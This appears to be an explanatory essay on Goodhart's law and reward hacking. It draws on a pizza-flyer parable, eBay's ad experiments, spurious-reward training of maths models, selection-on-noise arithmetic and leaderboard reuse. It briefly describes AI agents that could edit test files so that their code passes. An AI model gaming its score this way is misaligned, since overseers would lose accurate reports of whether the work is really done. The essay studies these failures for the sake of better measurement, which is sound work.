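# How a score can rise while the work gets worse: proxy gaming and reward hacking in AI optimisation loops

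## The pizza flyers, and what an optimisation loop is

In an optimisation loop, a person or a program proposes candidates, a scorer gives each one a number, and the loop keeps the candidates with the best numbers and repeats. Developers train AI models this way, and AI agents follow the same cycle when they edit a program or a document, check the score and edit again. The number is usually a proxy for what the people running the loop want, such as working software or a busier shop. A proxy can go up while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

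Economists and social scientists were writing about this problem by the 1970s, and it is now called Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. In AI, getting a high score in a way that fails the goal is usually called reward hacking. A story about a pizza shop illustrates most elements of the problem.

### The boy by the door

In *How to Tell If Your Scoreboard Is Lying to You*, Chris Lema (2026) describes a pizza shop owner who wants more customers and hires neighbourhood children to hand out flyers, each worth a dollar off a slice. To tell the hard workers from the ones who throw their flyers in the bin, the owner gives each child a different colour and makes a mark for that colour whenever a customer hands in a flyer. The boy with the blue flyers stands a few feet from the shop door, and every week blue gets more marks than all the other colours together. The owner starts wishing for ten more children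 like him.

Nobody broke a rule, and the owner counted correctly. Lema insists that the scoreboard, though accurate, was the problem, because it counted people who were coming in anyway toward the boy's total.

Lema, who writes about AI for business readers, published the story on 30 May 2026 as a warning about a way of working that Lema otherwise recommends. The user writes a rubric, which is a scored checklist of what good work looks like, and an AI system keeps making changes as long as the score improves. Because the software can compare scores but has no other way to tell whether the work is good, the loop may end up lowering the standard instead of improving the work. Lema concludes that the user's real job is to build a measure "that can't be gamed", which would be very hard, as Lema partly concedes. Lema thinks the blue-flyer outcome happens "more often than not" but gives no count.

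Jesse Frederik and Maurits Martijn had already told the story in 2019, in The Correspondent article *The new dot com bubble is here: it's called online advertising*. In their version, which does not mention colours, Luigi's Pizzeria hires three teenagers to give out coupons, and one does far better than the others. When they ask how, he explains that he stands in the pizzeria's waiting area. The English text probably appeared in early November, since *Digital advertising is not the dot com bubble, improper attribution is* (2019), a blog post of 20 November, places it a couple of weeks earlier; a Dutch version came first. That post proposed applying the word "bubble" to the way firms attribute sales to online advertising rather than to the advertising itself, which is closer to the point of the pizzeria story. Two months later another blog post, *Advertising Is A Bubble* (2020), used the article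 to explain why firms keep paying for targeted advertising despite evidence that it does not earn back its cost.

The flyers had colours by October 2021, when SparkToro's *What if Performance Advertising is Just an Analytics Scam?* told a longer version of the story and already called it "a famous marketing parable". Lorena, the owner, hires three people and gives them red, green and white flyers. After a month, nearly half of all sales involve a green flyer, while red and white each appear in fewer than 5% of orders. Lorena fires the red and white distributors and pays the green one a large bonus. At the end of the year, the accountant reports that transactions are up by about 10% but revenue is flat, because so many customers used the discount. Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's cofounder, has also told the story on LinkedIn as "The Parable of the Pizzeria".

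It is unclear whether anybody told this story before 2019. The most similar one is in an undated column, *People-Based Marketing's Biggest Problem*, by Andreas Reiffen, the founder of an advertising-technology firm. Reiffen imagines someone handing out 10% vouchers for a clothes shop in lower Manhattan and earning a commission on each one redeemed. On the first day the seller picks out tourists in a park who look like promising customers, and few of them ever reach the shop. On the second day the seller stands at the entrance to the mall and does better. After that the seller goes into the shop, hands vouchers to people queuing at the till, and does better still. "The better the numbers look, the less impact you actually have," Reiffen writes. Of all the versions, this one is closest to an AI loop, because the seller needs no cunning and only has to keep moving to wherever the score was higher.

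### The parts of a loop

An optimisation loop has six parts, and the pizza shop has all of them.

- The goal is what the people running the loop want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The owner wants customers who would not have come otherwise.
- The proxy, or score, is the number the loop actually raises. Here it is the count of flyers in each colour.
- The source of candidates supplies things to score. In the shop that means the children, or more exactly the ways of handing out flyers that they come up with.
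- The scorer produces the number. This is the owner at the till, making marks.
- The selection rule settles which candidates survive. Lema's owner has only the beginnings of one, a wish for more children like the blue boy. Lorena has a brutal one.
- Repetition feeds the result of one round into the next, week after week.

Without the selection rule and the repetition, the tally would do little damage beyond giving the owner a false opinion of one boy. Once the owner hires and fires on the tally, the whole workforce gradually moves to the doorway. *Examining Last Click Attribution & High Funnel Measurement*, an undated post by the marketing-measurement firm LiftLab, describes the loop at this point. Customers have used 10% of the coupons handed out at the shop door and 1% of those handed out at a mall a few blocks away, and the owner has to decide where to send people in the next round.

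A line of notation helps from here on. For any candidate x,

proxy(x) = goal(x) + discrepancy(x).

This equation is a definition and not yet a theory. It holds for every score because the discrepancy is defined as the proxy minus the goal, with both on the same scale. It matters because a loop that selects on the proxy selects on the sum of goal and discrepancy, so a point of either counts the same.

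Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set up the problem in nearly the same way. A "regulator" (their word for whoever is in charge) cares about a goal G(s), defined over the possible states s of some system, but lacks the information to act on it. The regulator therefore uses a metric M(s) and permits only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Optimisation pressure is how hard the loop searches for a high score, and it can be increased by raising c or trying more candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the trouble to grow as more power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they single out AI as the field where it matters most.

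The same six parts turn up in AI loops that otherwise look quite different from one another.

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. The model produces the candidates, often several answers to the same prompt. The scorer may be a test suite or a reward model, which is a second model that developers train to predict human ratings. Selection happens gradually over many rounds of training, each of which shifts the model a little towards the answers that scored well.

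Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. The repeated step is drawing an answer, so n directly measures the optimisation pressure.

An agent that edits code to pass tests proposes a change, runs the tests and keeps the change if more of them pass. The goal is a program that works for its users, but the tests cover only what their writer thought to check. In some set-ups the agent can also edit the test files, as if the boy could change the owner's tally sheet.

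A company choosing which model to release runs a much slower loop. The candidates are trained models, the scorers are benchmarks and human raters, and the selection rule is whatever the decision-makers agree on. Each choice may involve only a few candidates, but staff reuse what raised the last model's scores when they train the next one, so selection pressure builds up across releases.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

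Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated what is now called Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", Goodhart wrote, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Suppose the stock of money and total spending have moved together for years, and a central bank starts steering the stock of money to control spending. Lenders and borrowers adjust to the new policy, and the old relationship may break down.

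Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, probably stated the idea before Goodhart. Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant also think Campbell arguably has precedence. They quote him in a footnote as writing, "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". Campbell adds, as Goodhart does not, that the indicator will also be more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes" that people set it up to monitor. He is describing people who have a reason to make the correlation in Goodhart's sentence fail, and the damage they do in the process.

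The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written more harshly a year earlier that such a measure becomes a bad one. Her own example was the 2.1, the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects a 2.1, the less it separates one student from another.

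### Three claims that people run together

These sentences do not all make the same claim. Arguments about proxies often treat three different claims as if they were the same, but a loop can confirm one of them without confirming the others.

Strathern's example supports the claim that the score stops being informative. If nearly every applicant has a 2.1, an employer learns little from it, even though the students may know more than those in any earlier year. Manheim and Garrabrant base their definition of a Goodhart effect on this claim, calling it a "collapse of the statistical relationship" between the goal and the proxy under optimisation. In one of their cases, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests that used to go together will probably correlate less well afterwards, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this does not make the overall outcome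 worse than if the teacher had done nothing. Decoupling means that the link between changes in the score and changes in the goal breaks down during optimisation.

A separate claim is that the goal stops improving. In Lorena's accounts, for example, green flyers appear in nearly half the transactions, but revenue has not changed. The loop wastes money and effort, but it has not yet made the shop poorer.

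The strongest claim is that the goal gets worse. Suppose the owner trusts the tally and moves every child to the doorway. The other children no longer bring in people from across town, and the regulars now pay a dollar less per slice, so the takings fall while the flyer count climbs. Raising a proxy past the point where the goal starts to get worse is called overoptimisation.

The notation keeps the cases apart. Between two rounds of a loop,

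change in proxy = change in goal + change in discrepancy.

When the score rises by 10 points, the owner can't tell from the score alone what happened to the goal. The goal may have risen by 10 with the discrepancy unchanged, stayed the same while the discrepancy grew by 10, or fallen by 5 while the discrepancy grew by 15.

The claims need not describe successive stages of one decline, in which the score first becomes uninformative, then progress stalls and then things get worse. In Reiffen's story, results are getting worse while the score is still informative. If better commission figures reliably mean less impact, a shop that knew this could treat an improvement in them as a sign that impact had fallen. Manheim and Garrabrant open by describing optimisation that has become "ineffective or harmful", which covers both stalled progress and decline, but their formal definition a few paragraphs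 later requires neither.

### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by how they come about. Garrabrant had proposed the four headings in an earlier piece, and the paper defines them more carefully:

- *Regressional*: picking the highest score also picks for luck and error, so the winner is usually not as good as its score.
- *Extremal*: very high scores come from unusual conditions, where the familiar relationship between score and goal may no longer hold.
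- *Causal*: the person in charge acts on the score, or on something connected to it, and the action itself breaks the link.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims, knowing what the measure is, exploits it at the expense of the goal.

Selecting on an inexact measure is enough to produce the regressional kind, which Manheim and Garrabrant say "cannot be avoided". An example of the extremal kind is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. For the causal kind, they give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. The grades rise although nobody has learned anything, so they become useless as a measure of learning. Their best-known adversarial case is the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India that they say may be a legend. In the story, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

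The blue boy fits the cobra pattern fairly well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of that pattern, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the person in charge had overlooked or assumed was fixed, and changes it. The owner assumed the children would go out into the neighbourhood, so he overlooked the choice of where to stand, and the boy changed that. But the four kinds often occur together, and the parable doesn't strictly need an adversary. If the owner had drawn lots for positions and the boy had been placed by the door without trying to win, blue would still have come first every week.

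## Credit for results that would have happened anyway

The pizza shop owner wanted to know how many customers came because of the blue boy, but the tally shows how many customers the boy met on their way to the till.

Answering that takes a comparison with something that never happened. The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same shop, in the same week, if the boy had stayed at home. The incremental effect is the difference he made: the number of customers with him there, minus the number there would have been without him. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same week, and a flyer looks the same whether or not it brought the customer in. For each child,

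flyers redeemed = new customers + customers who would have come anyway.

This is the equation proxy = goal + discrepancy again, with the people who were coming anyway as the discrepancy.

### The arithmetic at the till

Suppose customers redeem 200 blue flyers and 40 green flyers in a week. Only 5 of the customers with blue flyers would otherwise have stayed away, compared with 30 of those with green flyers. The shop makes $2 on a full-price slice and $1 on a slice sold with a flyer.

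Blue's 5 new customers are worth 5 × $2 = $10, but the discount on 200 slices costs $200, so the shop is $190 worse off than if he had stayed at home. Green's 30 new customers are worth $60 and the discounts cost $40, a gain of $20. At these prices, and leaving out wages, a child earns money for the shop only if more than half of the child's redeemed flyers come from new customers. Green's share is 75% and blue's is 2.5%.

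Now the owner closes the loop by hiring more boys like blue. Say there are five children, one at the door and four in the streets, each of the four with green's results. Every week the owner replaces one street child with another doorway boy. As long as there are enough regulars to go round, the weekly figures change like this:

| Children at the door | Flyers redeemed | New customers | Effect on weekly profit |
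|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 125 | −$110 |
| 2 | 520 | 100 | −$320 |
| 3 | 680 | 75 | −$530 |
| 4 | 840 | 50 | −$740 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25 | −$950 |

Each replacement adds 160 to the flyer count and costs the shop another $210 a week. The count stops rising once every regular has a flyer, but by then the shop is selling almost every slice at a discount.

### eBay switches off its ads

An online advert can get credit for a visit that would have happened anyway when people click it on their way to a shop they had already decided to visit. Firms pay search engines a fee for each click on links shown above the free results. Many bid on their own names, so a person who types "macys" may see a paid link to Macy's directly above a free link to the same page. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports what happened when eBay stopped paying for such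 ads.

In March 2012 eBay dropped its ads for searches containing the word "eBay" on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines, and kept them on Google for comparison. Clicks from Microsoft's engine fell by 5.6%, but most of that drop seems to have been seasonal. After adjusting for traffic from the other engines, Blake and colleagues put the loss at about 0.5% of all clicks, because people used the free link instead. The paper also says that 99.5% of the forgone ad clicks were recovered, which is slightly too high, since by its own footnote the missing clicks came to about 1.5% of the paid ones. In a later test in Germany, eBay switched off these ads in 8 of the 16 states, chosen at random, and found no measurable effect on revenue, though with so few regions the test could have missed a small one.

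Searches such as "used gibson les paul" are a harder case, since the person may not know that eBay has guitars. eBay was bidding on more than 100 million keywords and combinations of this kind. The researchers picked 133 of the 210 US media-market regions at random, split them into two groups with similar sales histories, and tossed a coin to decide which group would lose its ads. eBay then stopped bidding in that group's 68 regions for 60 days. Attributed sales, meaning purchases within 24 hours of a click on a Google ad, fell there by more than 72%, but total sales barely changed. The ads had been adding an estimated 0.66% to total sales, an amount that Blake and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

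More than half of the lost ad clicks were not replaced by visits through other routes. The ads had therefore caused visits, but most of those visits did not lead to extra purchases. A firm that ran the same careful experiment but counted clicks instead of purchases would still have overrated its ads.

The usual way to estimate the return on advertising is to use a regression to measure how much higher revenue is where and when the firm spends more. For eBay, a simple regression gives a return of 4,173%, and controlling for region and date lowers it to 1,632%. The experiment gives −63%, with a 95% interval from −124% to −3%. Based on public figures for eBay's US business, about $51 million of ads brought in about $19 million of revenue. A return of −100% would mean that the ads brought in nothing, so the interval is consistent with useless ads and narrowly excludes ads that broke even. The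 regression overestimates the return because eBay paid by the click, so it spent most where people were already looking to buy.

The ads did bring in new users, and they raised purchases by people who had bought only one or two things on eBay in the previous year or had not bought for more than a year. The effect was close to zero for more frequent buyers, who did most of the clicking and so accounted for most of the cost. Their clicks were like the blue flyers in the parable. The result may not apply to a new, unknown shop. It also covers only the short run, though Blake and colleagues doubt that long-run benefits are large when most of the money is spent on customers who know the site well.

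The same test works for anyone or anything that gets credit for a result. The tester removes it at random from some places or periods, keeps it in the others, and compares the goal itself, which for eBay was total sales, not attributed sales. The pizza shop owner could toss a coin every Monday to decide whether the blue boy works that week. Tossing a coin is better than choosing the weeks by hand, because the owner might send him home whenever trade was slow. With the figures above, the shop would make on average $190 more in a week without him. It could take a long time to see this, though. If weekly profit has a standard deviation of $400, the owner needs about 36 weeks with the boy and 36 without him before the difference is twice its standard error.

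Few firms followed eBay's example. After eBay's results reached the press in March 2013, Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, used bidding data from Microsoft's Bing to study how other advertisers responded. Among firms that, like eBay, rarely faced rival ads on their own names, about 11% stopped buying such ads. Firms did not begin to experiment more. Many could already have estimated the effect of their ads from sharp breaks in their past advertising, but firms whose ads had tiny effects kept advertising as much as firms whose ads had large ones. Rao and Simonov suspect that marketing managers gain little from evidence that would shrink their budgets. Some firms had a good reason to keep buying the ads, because a rival that gets the top slot on a search for a firm's name takes roughly 18 percentage points of the clicks.

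### Coin tosses that raise mathematics scores

When a new training method raises a model's benchmark score, its developers face the question of whether the score would have risen anyway. If they rewarded the model for correct answers, they usually infer that it learned from the rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Spurious Rewards* by removing the information from the rewards and leaving the rest of the training unchanged.

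Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, before reinforcement learning. With ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the score rose by 29.1 percentage points. It rose by 21.4 points when a coin toss decided each reward, and by 24.1 when the program rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution. If the gains simply add up, rewarding correct answers instead of random ones accounts for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points.

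Scores for Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or fell when the models were trained with random or incorrect rewards. Qwen's gains shrank on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the score rose because the model wrote Python code more often, which it already tended to do. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included code in 65% of its answers, although it had no means of running it. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without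 any training.

Random rewards may strengthen a model's existing habits because the training algorithm, GRPO, clips its updates. GRPO scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same problem, so without clipping, random rewards should push up as often as they push down and cancel out. Clipping limits how far one update can raise the probability of a piece of text, as a percentage of its current probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, it never reaches the limit, while a rare word soon does. On balance, the noise may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the gain from random rewards was no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by chance. In a February 2026 revision, they make clipping their main explanation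 and say that large gains of this sort need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test during its original training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen completed none this way on a newer set of problems. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems. On these, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement, and random rewards made training unstable.

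The starting score is also open to doubt. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format, a fixed wrapper around each question, badly hurt the untrained model's performance, and that much of the gain from training only restored what the model could already do without the wrapper. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including this one, with official or standardised figures for the same models. Most of the papers' starting scores were too low, so better prompting might have produced much of the improvement without training. The comparison uses published scores from different set-ups, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. The counterfactual here is an untrained model with a decent prompt, which is much easier to test than eBay's counterfactual was.

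Researchers have not settled whether clipping or contamination explains the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of the tokens (the word fragments that models write) and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. Random rewards also helped a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model's output, but did little for a smaller Qwen model that may have seen the test. Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit because they produce few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. That seems a better explanation of why a strong model loses little than of why it gains. Their Llama result also doesn't rule out contamination, since they report signs of it in both the base model and the stronger model it learned from. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the effect to the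 algorithm, because simpler training methods left performance flat under random rewards, while GRPO could raise or lower it substantially.

More recent evidence suggests that the gains depend on the model's state before the extra training begins. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two snapshots of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more task-focused data had begun. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. On answers written by the later snapshot, the later snapshot gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On answers written by the earlier snapshot, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. They also found gains on synthetic problems, which memorised test questions cannot explain.

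In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Training with coin-toss rewards raised a later OLMo-2 snapshot's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of such gains as an open question.

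The dispute matters little for deciding what gets the credit, because a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. Whatever raised the scores was already in the model, the algorithm or the test. The explanations differ on whether the model got better at mathematics. If training made a useful habit more frequent, the model does solve more problems, and the only mistake is to credit the reward. But the model may be no better at mathematics if training helped it recall memorised answers.

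A researcher who tests reward designs only on this model risks finding that nearly all of them work. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both did well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, gave no gain on the other models.

### Whether the loop is to blame

There was nothing wrong with the count of blue flyers, which would be a good way to work out what the discounts cost. The owner's mistake was to take it as evidence that the blue flyers brought the customers in. An automated loop has no later stage at which someone could interpret the number correctly. If its rule is to keep the highest scorer, the score is used as credit every time the rule runs. Interpreting the number correctly is also harder than it sounds. eBay could follow individual visitors from ad to purchase,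 and in 2013 Google advised advertisers to calculate their return from the sales made through their ads, which repeats the owner's mistake.

The error was also arguably there before any optimisation. Blue's 195 regulars were in the count in the first week, before the owner had hired anybody based on it. If the count never tracked new customers, there was no relationship to collapse, so the parable is about bad accounting rather than a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

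But the count may have been a good measure at first. Suppose all the children start out in the streets and have 20, 40 and 60 flyers redeemed, three-quarters of them by new customers for each child. The count ranks the children perfectly, and an owner who checked it against the number of new customers would be right to trust it. It fails only when somebody tries handing out flyers in the doorway, and a prize for the highest count gives the children a reason to try. Reiffen's voucher seller drifted from the park to the queue at the till in the same way.

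The loop also makes the error more expensive, as the rising losses in the table show, and gradually removes the evidence of it. While some children still work the streets, the owner might notice unfamiliar customers holding green flyers. Once every child is at the door, they all hand flyers to the same regulars and get similar counts, so the owner has nothing to compare them with. eBay had much the same problem while its ads ran nationwide, and it had to stop them in 68 regions to find out what they were worth.

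## Selecting on a noisy score: why the winner is overrated

Suppose the pizza shop owner fixes the tally so that it counts only customers who would otherwise have stayed away. The weekly counts still vary with the weather, who happens to be hungry and how well the owner remembers faces. The child with the most marks this week is probably a good worker who was also lucky, so that child's count will usually be lower next week.

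This is the regressional kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy. They assume the discrepancy is random noise with a normal distribution, or bell curve.

### How much of a high score is luck

Assume that G and ξ are independent and normal, and measure both from the average candidate, so that each is zero on average. Let λ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality:

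λ = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

Now take the quantity G − λM. Its covariance with M is Var(G) − λ(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which is zero. For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the average of G − λM stays at zero whatever the score turns out to be. Therefore

E[G | M = m] = λm.

If the two variances both equal 1, then λ is ½, and a candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A score of 4 could come from a quality of 4 and no luck, or from a quality of 2 and luck of 2. Under the bell curve the second combination is about 55 times as likely, because it requires two fairly unusual values rather than one extremely unusual value.

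When the average isn't zero, the estimate moves towards the average. If essays average 60 marks and λ is ½, the best guess of the true mark for an essay marked 90 is 75. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

If the scorer is equally noisy for every candidate, this correction doesn't change the ranking, and picking the top score is still the best choice. If the noise differs between candidates, the correction can change the ranking. Suppose Var(G) is 1, candidate A scores 3 on a rough test with a noise variance of 9, and candidate B scores 2 on a careful test with a noise variance of 0.25. A's expected quality is 0.3 and B's is 1.6, so a loop that keeps the highest score would choose A even though B has the higher expected quality.

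### The best of n candidates

Suppose a loop uses best-of-n with n = 10, and quality and noise each have a variance of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.18, half of which is quality.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality of the best candidate |
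|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The overstatement grows from 1.09 to 2.29 as the number of candidates increases, but the winner's quality rises too. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.68 to that quality, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.52. The last column shows the quality of the winner a perfect scorer would pick from the same batch. The noisy scorer's winner has about 71% of that quality at every batch size.

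Scoring each candidate several times can be better than scoring more candidates once. Suppose the loop has a budget of 400 scorings. If it scores 400 candidates once each, the winner's expected quality is about 2.10, and its score overstates that by about another 2.10. If it scores 100 candidates four times each and averages the scores, the noise variance falls to a quarter, the winner's expected quality rises to 2.24 and the overstatement falls to 0.56. Averaging reduces only errors that change from one scoring to the next, so it won't correct a judge that consistently favours long answers.

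Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign". They drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and write c for the covariance between them. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, they show that the expected goal is approximately

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c) × m.

With c = 0 this is λm again. If c is negative enough, the fraction can exceed 1, which means the winner is better than its score. This happens, for example, when a strict marker gives every essay exactly half the marks it deserves. Majka and El-Mhamdi also assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that the fraction is positive and the goal keeps rising. A discrepancy that breaks their assumptions, for instance by having far more extreme values than a bell curve does, can cancel or reverse the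 gain.

Even in the benign case, the score becomes less useful for telling the top candidates apart. With both variances equal to 1, score and quality have a correlation of 0.71 across all candidates, but only 0.27 among those that score above 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises. This is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Someone who looked only at the top candidates might conclude that the score was worthless, even though selecting on it was still improving the results.

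### One test, many attempts

Developers usually choose between versions of a model using a validation set, which is a set of questions they keep out of training. A version's score is its accuracy on all questions of that type plus an error that depends on which questions are in the set, so M = G + ξ applies again. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If a developer tries 100 versions that all have this true accuracy, and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 83%.

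Running the test again doesn't help, because the same questions produce the same error. But it is too pessimistic to assume that the versions' errors are independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best of the 100 will score only about 81%.

A loop can do more damage than this, because it uses each score to decide what to try next. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions. Suppose a website scores any set of answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Somebody who has never seen the questions submits 400 sets of coin tosses. The scores cluster around 50%, and the best is probably near 55%. They then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and, for each question, take the majority answer across all 400 sets. The adjusted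 sets average about 51.3%, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. The resulting answers score about 69% on this test but would score 50% on any other.

Ordinary loops do a milder version of this unintentionally. They keep the changes that raised the score, and some of those changes only happened to suit these particular questions. AI research agents run the same risk. In *MAGNET*, Kim and Park (2026) describe an agent that tried about 5,000 configurations against the same 592 videos, and they warn of this kind of overfitting.

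### Rationing the test

In 2015 two groups of researchers proposed ways to reuse a test safely by limiting what each answer gives away. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put a procedure called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-back data. Whoever runs it sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. It then works like this:

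1. The analyst asks for a number, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. The procedure computes that number on the training data and on the held-back data, and compares the gap with the threshold, adding some random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is small, the analyst gets the training figure and learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is large, the analyst gets the held-back figure with noise added, and the budget falls by one.
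5. Once the budget is gone, the procedure stops answering.

An analyst whose model does generalise can therefore ask many questions, because agreement doesn't count against the limit. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one record would barely alter the probability of any set of answers. The analyst can therefore learn almost nothing about individual records, and has little chance of tailoring a model to them.

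The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows, though. Dwork and colleagues show that changing one record can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn) for a budget B, a noise level σ and n held-back records. With 10,000 records, a noise level of one percentage point and a budget of 10, the factor is 1.22. With a budget of 100 it is 7.4, which guarantees little. The proven limits on error are also loose. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a bound that, with a threshold of one percentage point and a 5% chance of failure, can never guarantee an error below about 4.5 percentage points, although actual errors may be much smaller.

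Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for public leaderboards. The organiser sets a minimum step, records the best score so far, and scores each new entry on the hidden test. If the entry beats the best score by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again.

With a step of 5 points, the person tossing coins would see 50% almost every time. The chance that at least one of the 400 sets would score above 55% is roughly one in four. The majority trick would fail because they would never learn which sets had scored slightly above half. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best published score grows very slowly with the number of entries. But an honest entrant with a real improvement of 2 points would learn nothing either.

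### Less overfitting than feared

Four years later, two large studies found that reusing tests had mostly done no harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two long-used image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

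The pattern of those drops doesn't fit overfitting. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, gains on it should have been smaller on the new one. Instead, the gains were larger on the new test, and the ranking of models stayed much the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

In competitions on the website Kaggle, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout, and the organisers use another part only once, for the final ranking. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred of these competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019).

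The formula for λ partly explains the ImageNet result. Researchers scored their models on 50,000 images, so the sampling error for a model with 75% accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, while the models' scores differed by many points. Nearly all the variance in scores came from real differences between models, so λ was close to 1.

Tests for language models are often far smaller. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so at 50% accuracy the standard deviation of a score is about 9 points, and the best of ten equally good models would score around 64% if their errors were independent. Language models may also have seen the test in training, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have with MATH-500. Neither of the 2019 studies was designed to measure the effect of such exposure.

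### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 50-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 57% of the votes between the two. Because visitors keep supplying new prompts and votes, reuse should be less of a problem for Arena than for a fixed test.

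But companies can also enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores in private and then decide what to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these entries. From January to March 2025, their script collected 5,864 battles, asked the models to identify themselves and voted only for ties, to avoid disturbing the ranking. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. The attributions depend on the models' own answers, and the period included a big Meta launch, so Meta's total may be unusually high. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, one provider tested 27 variants and then released a model that took second place.

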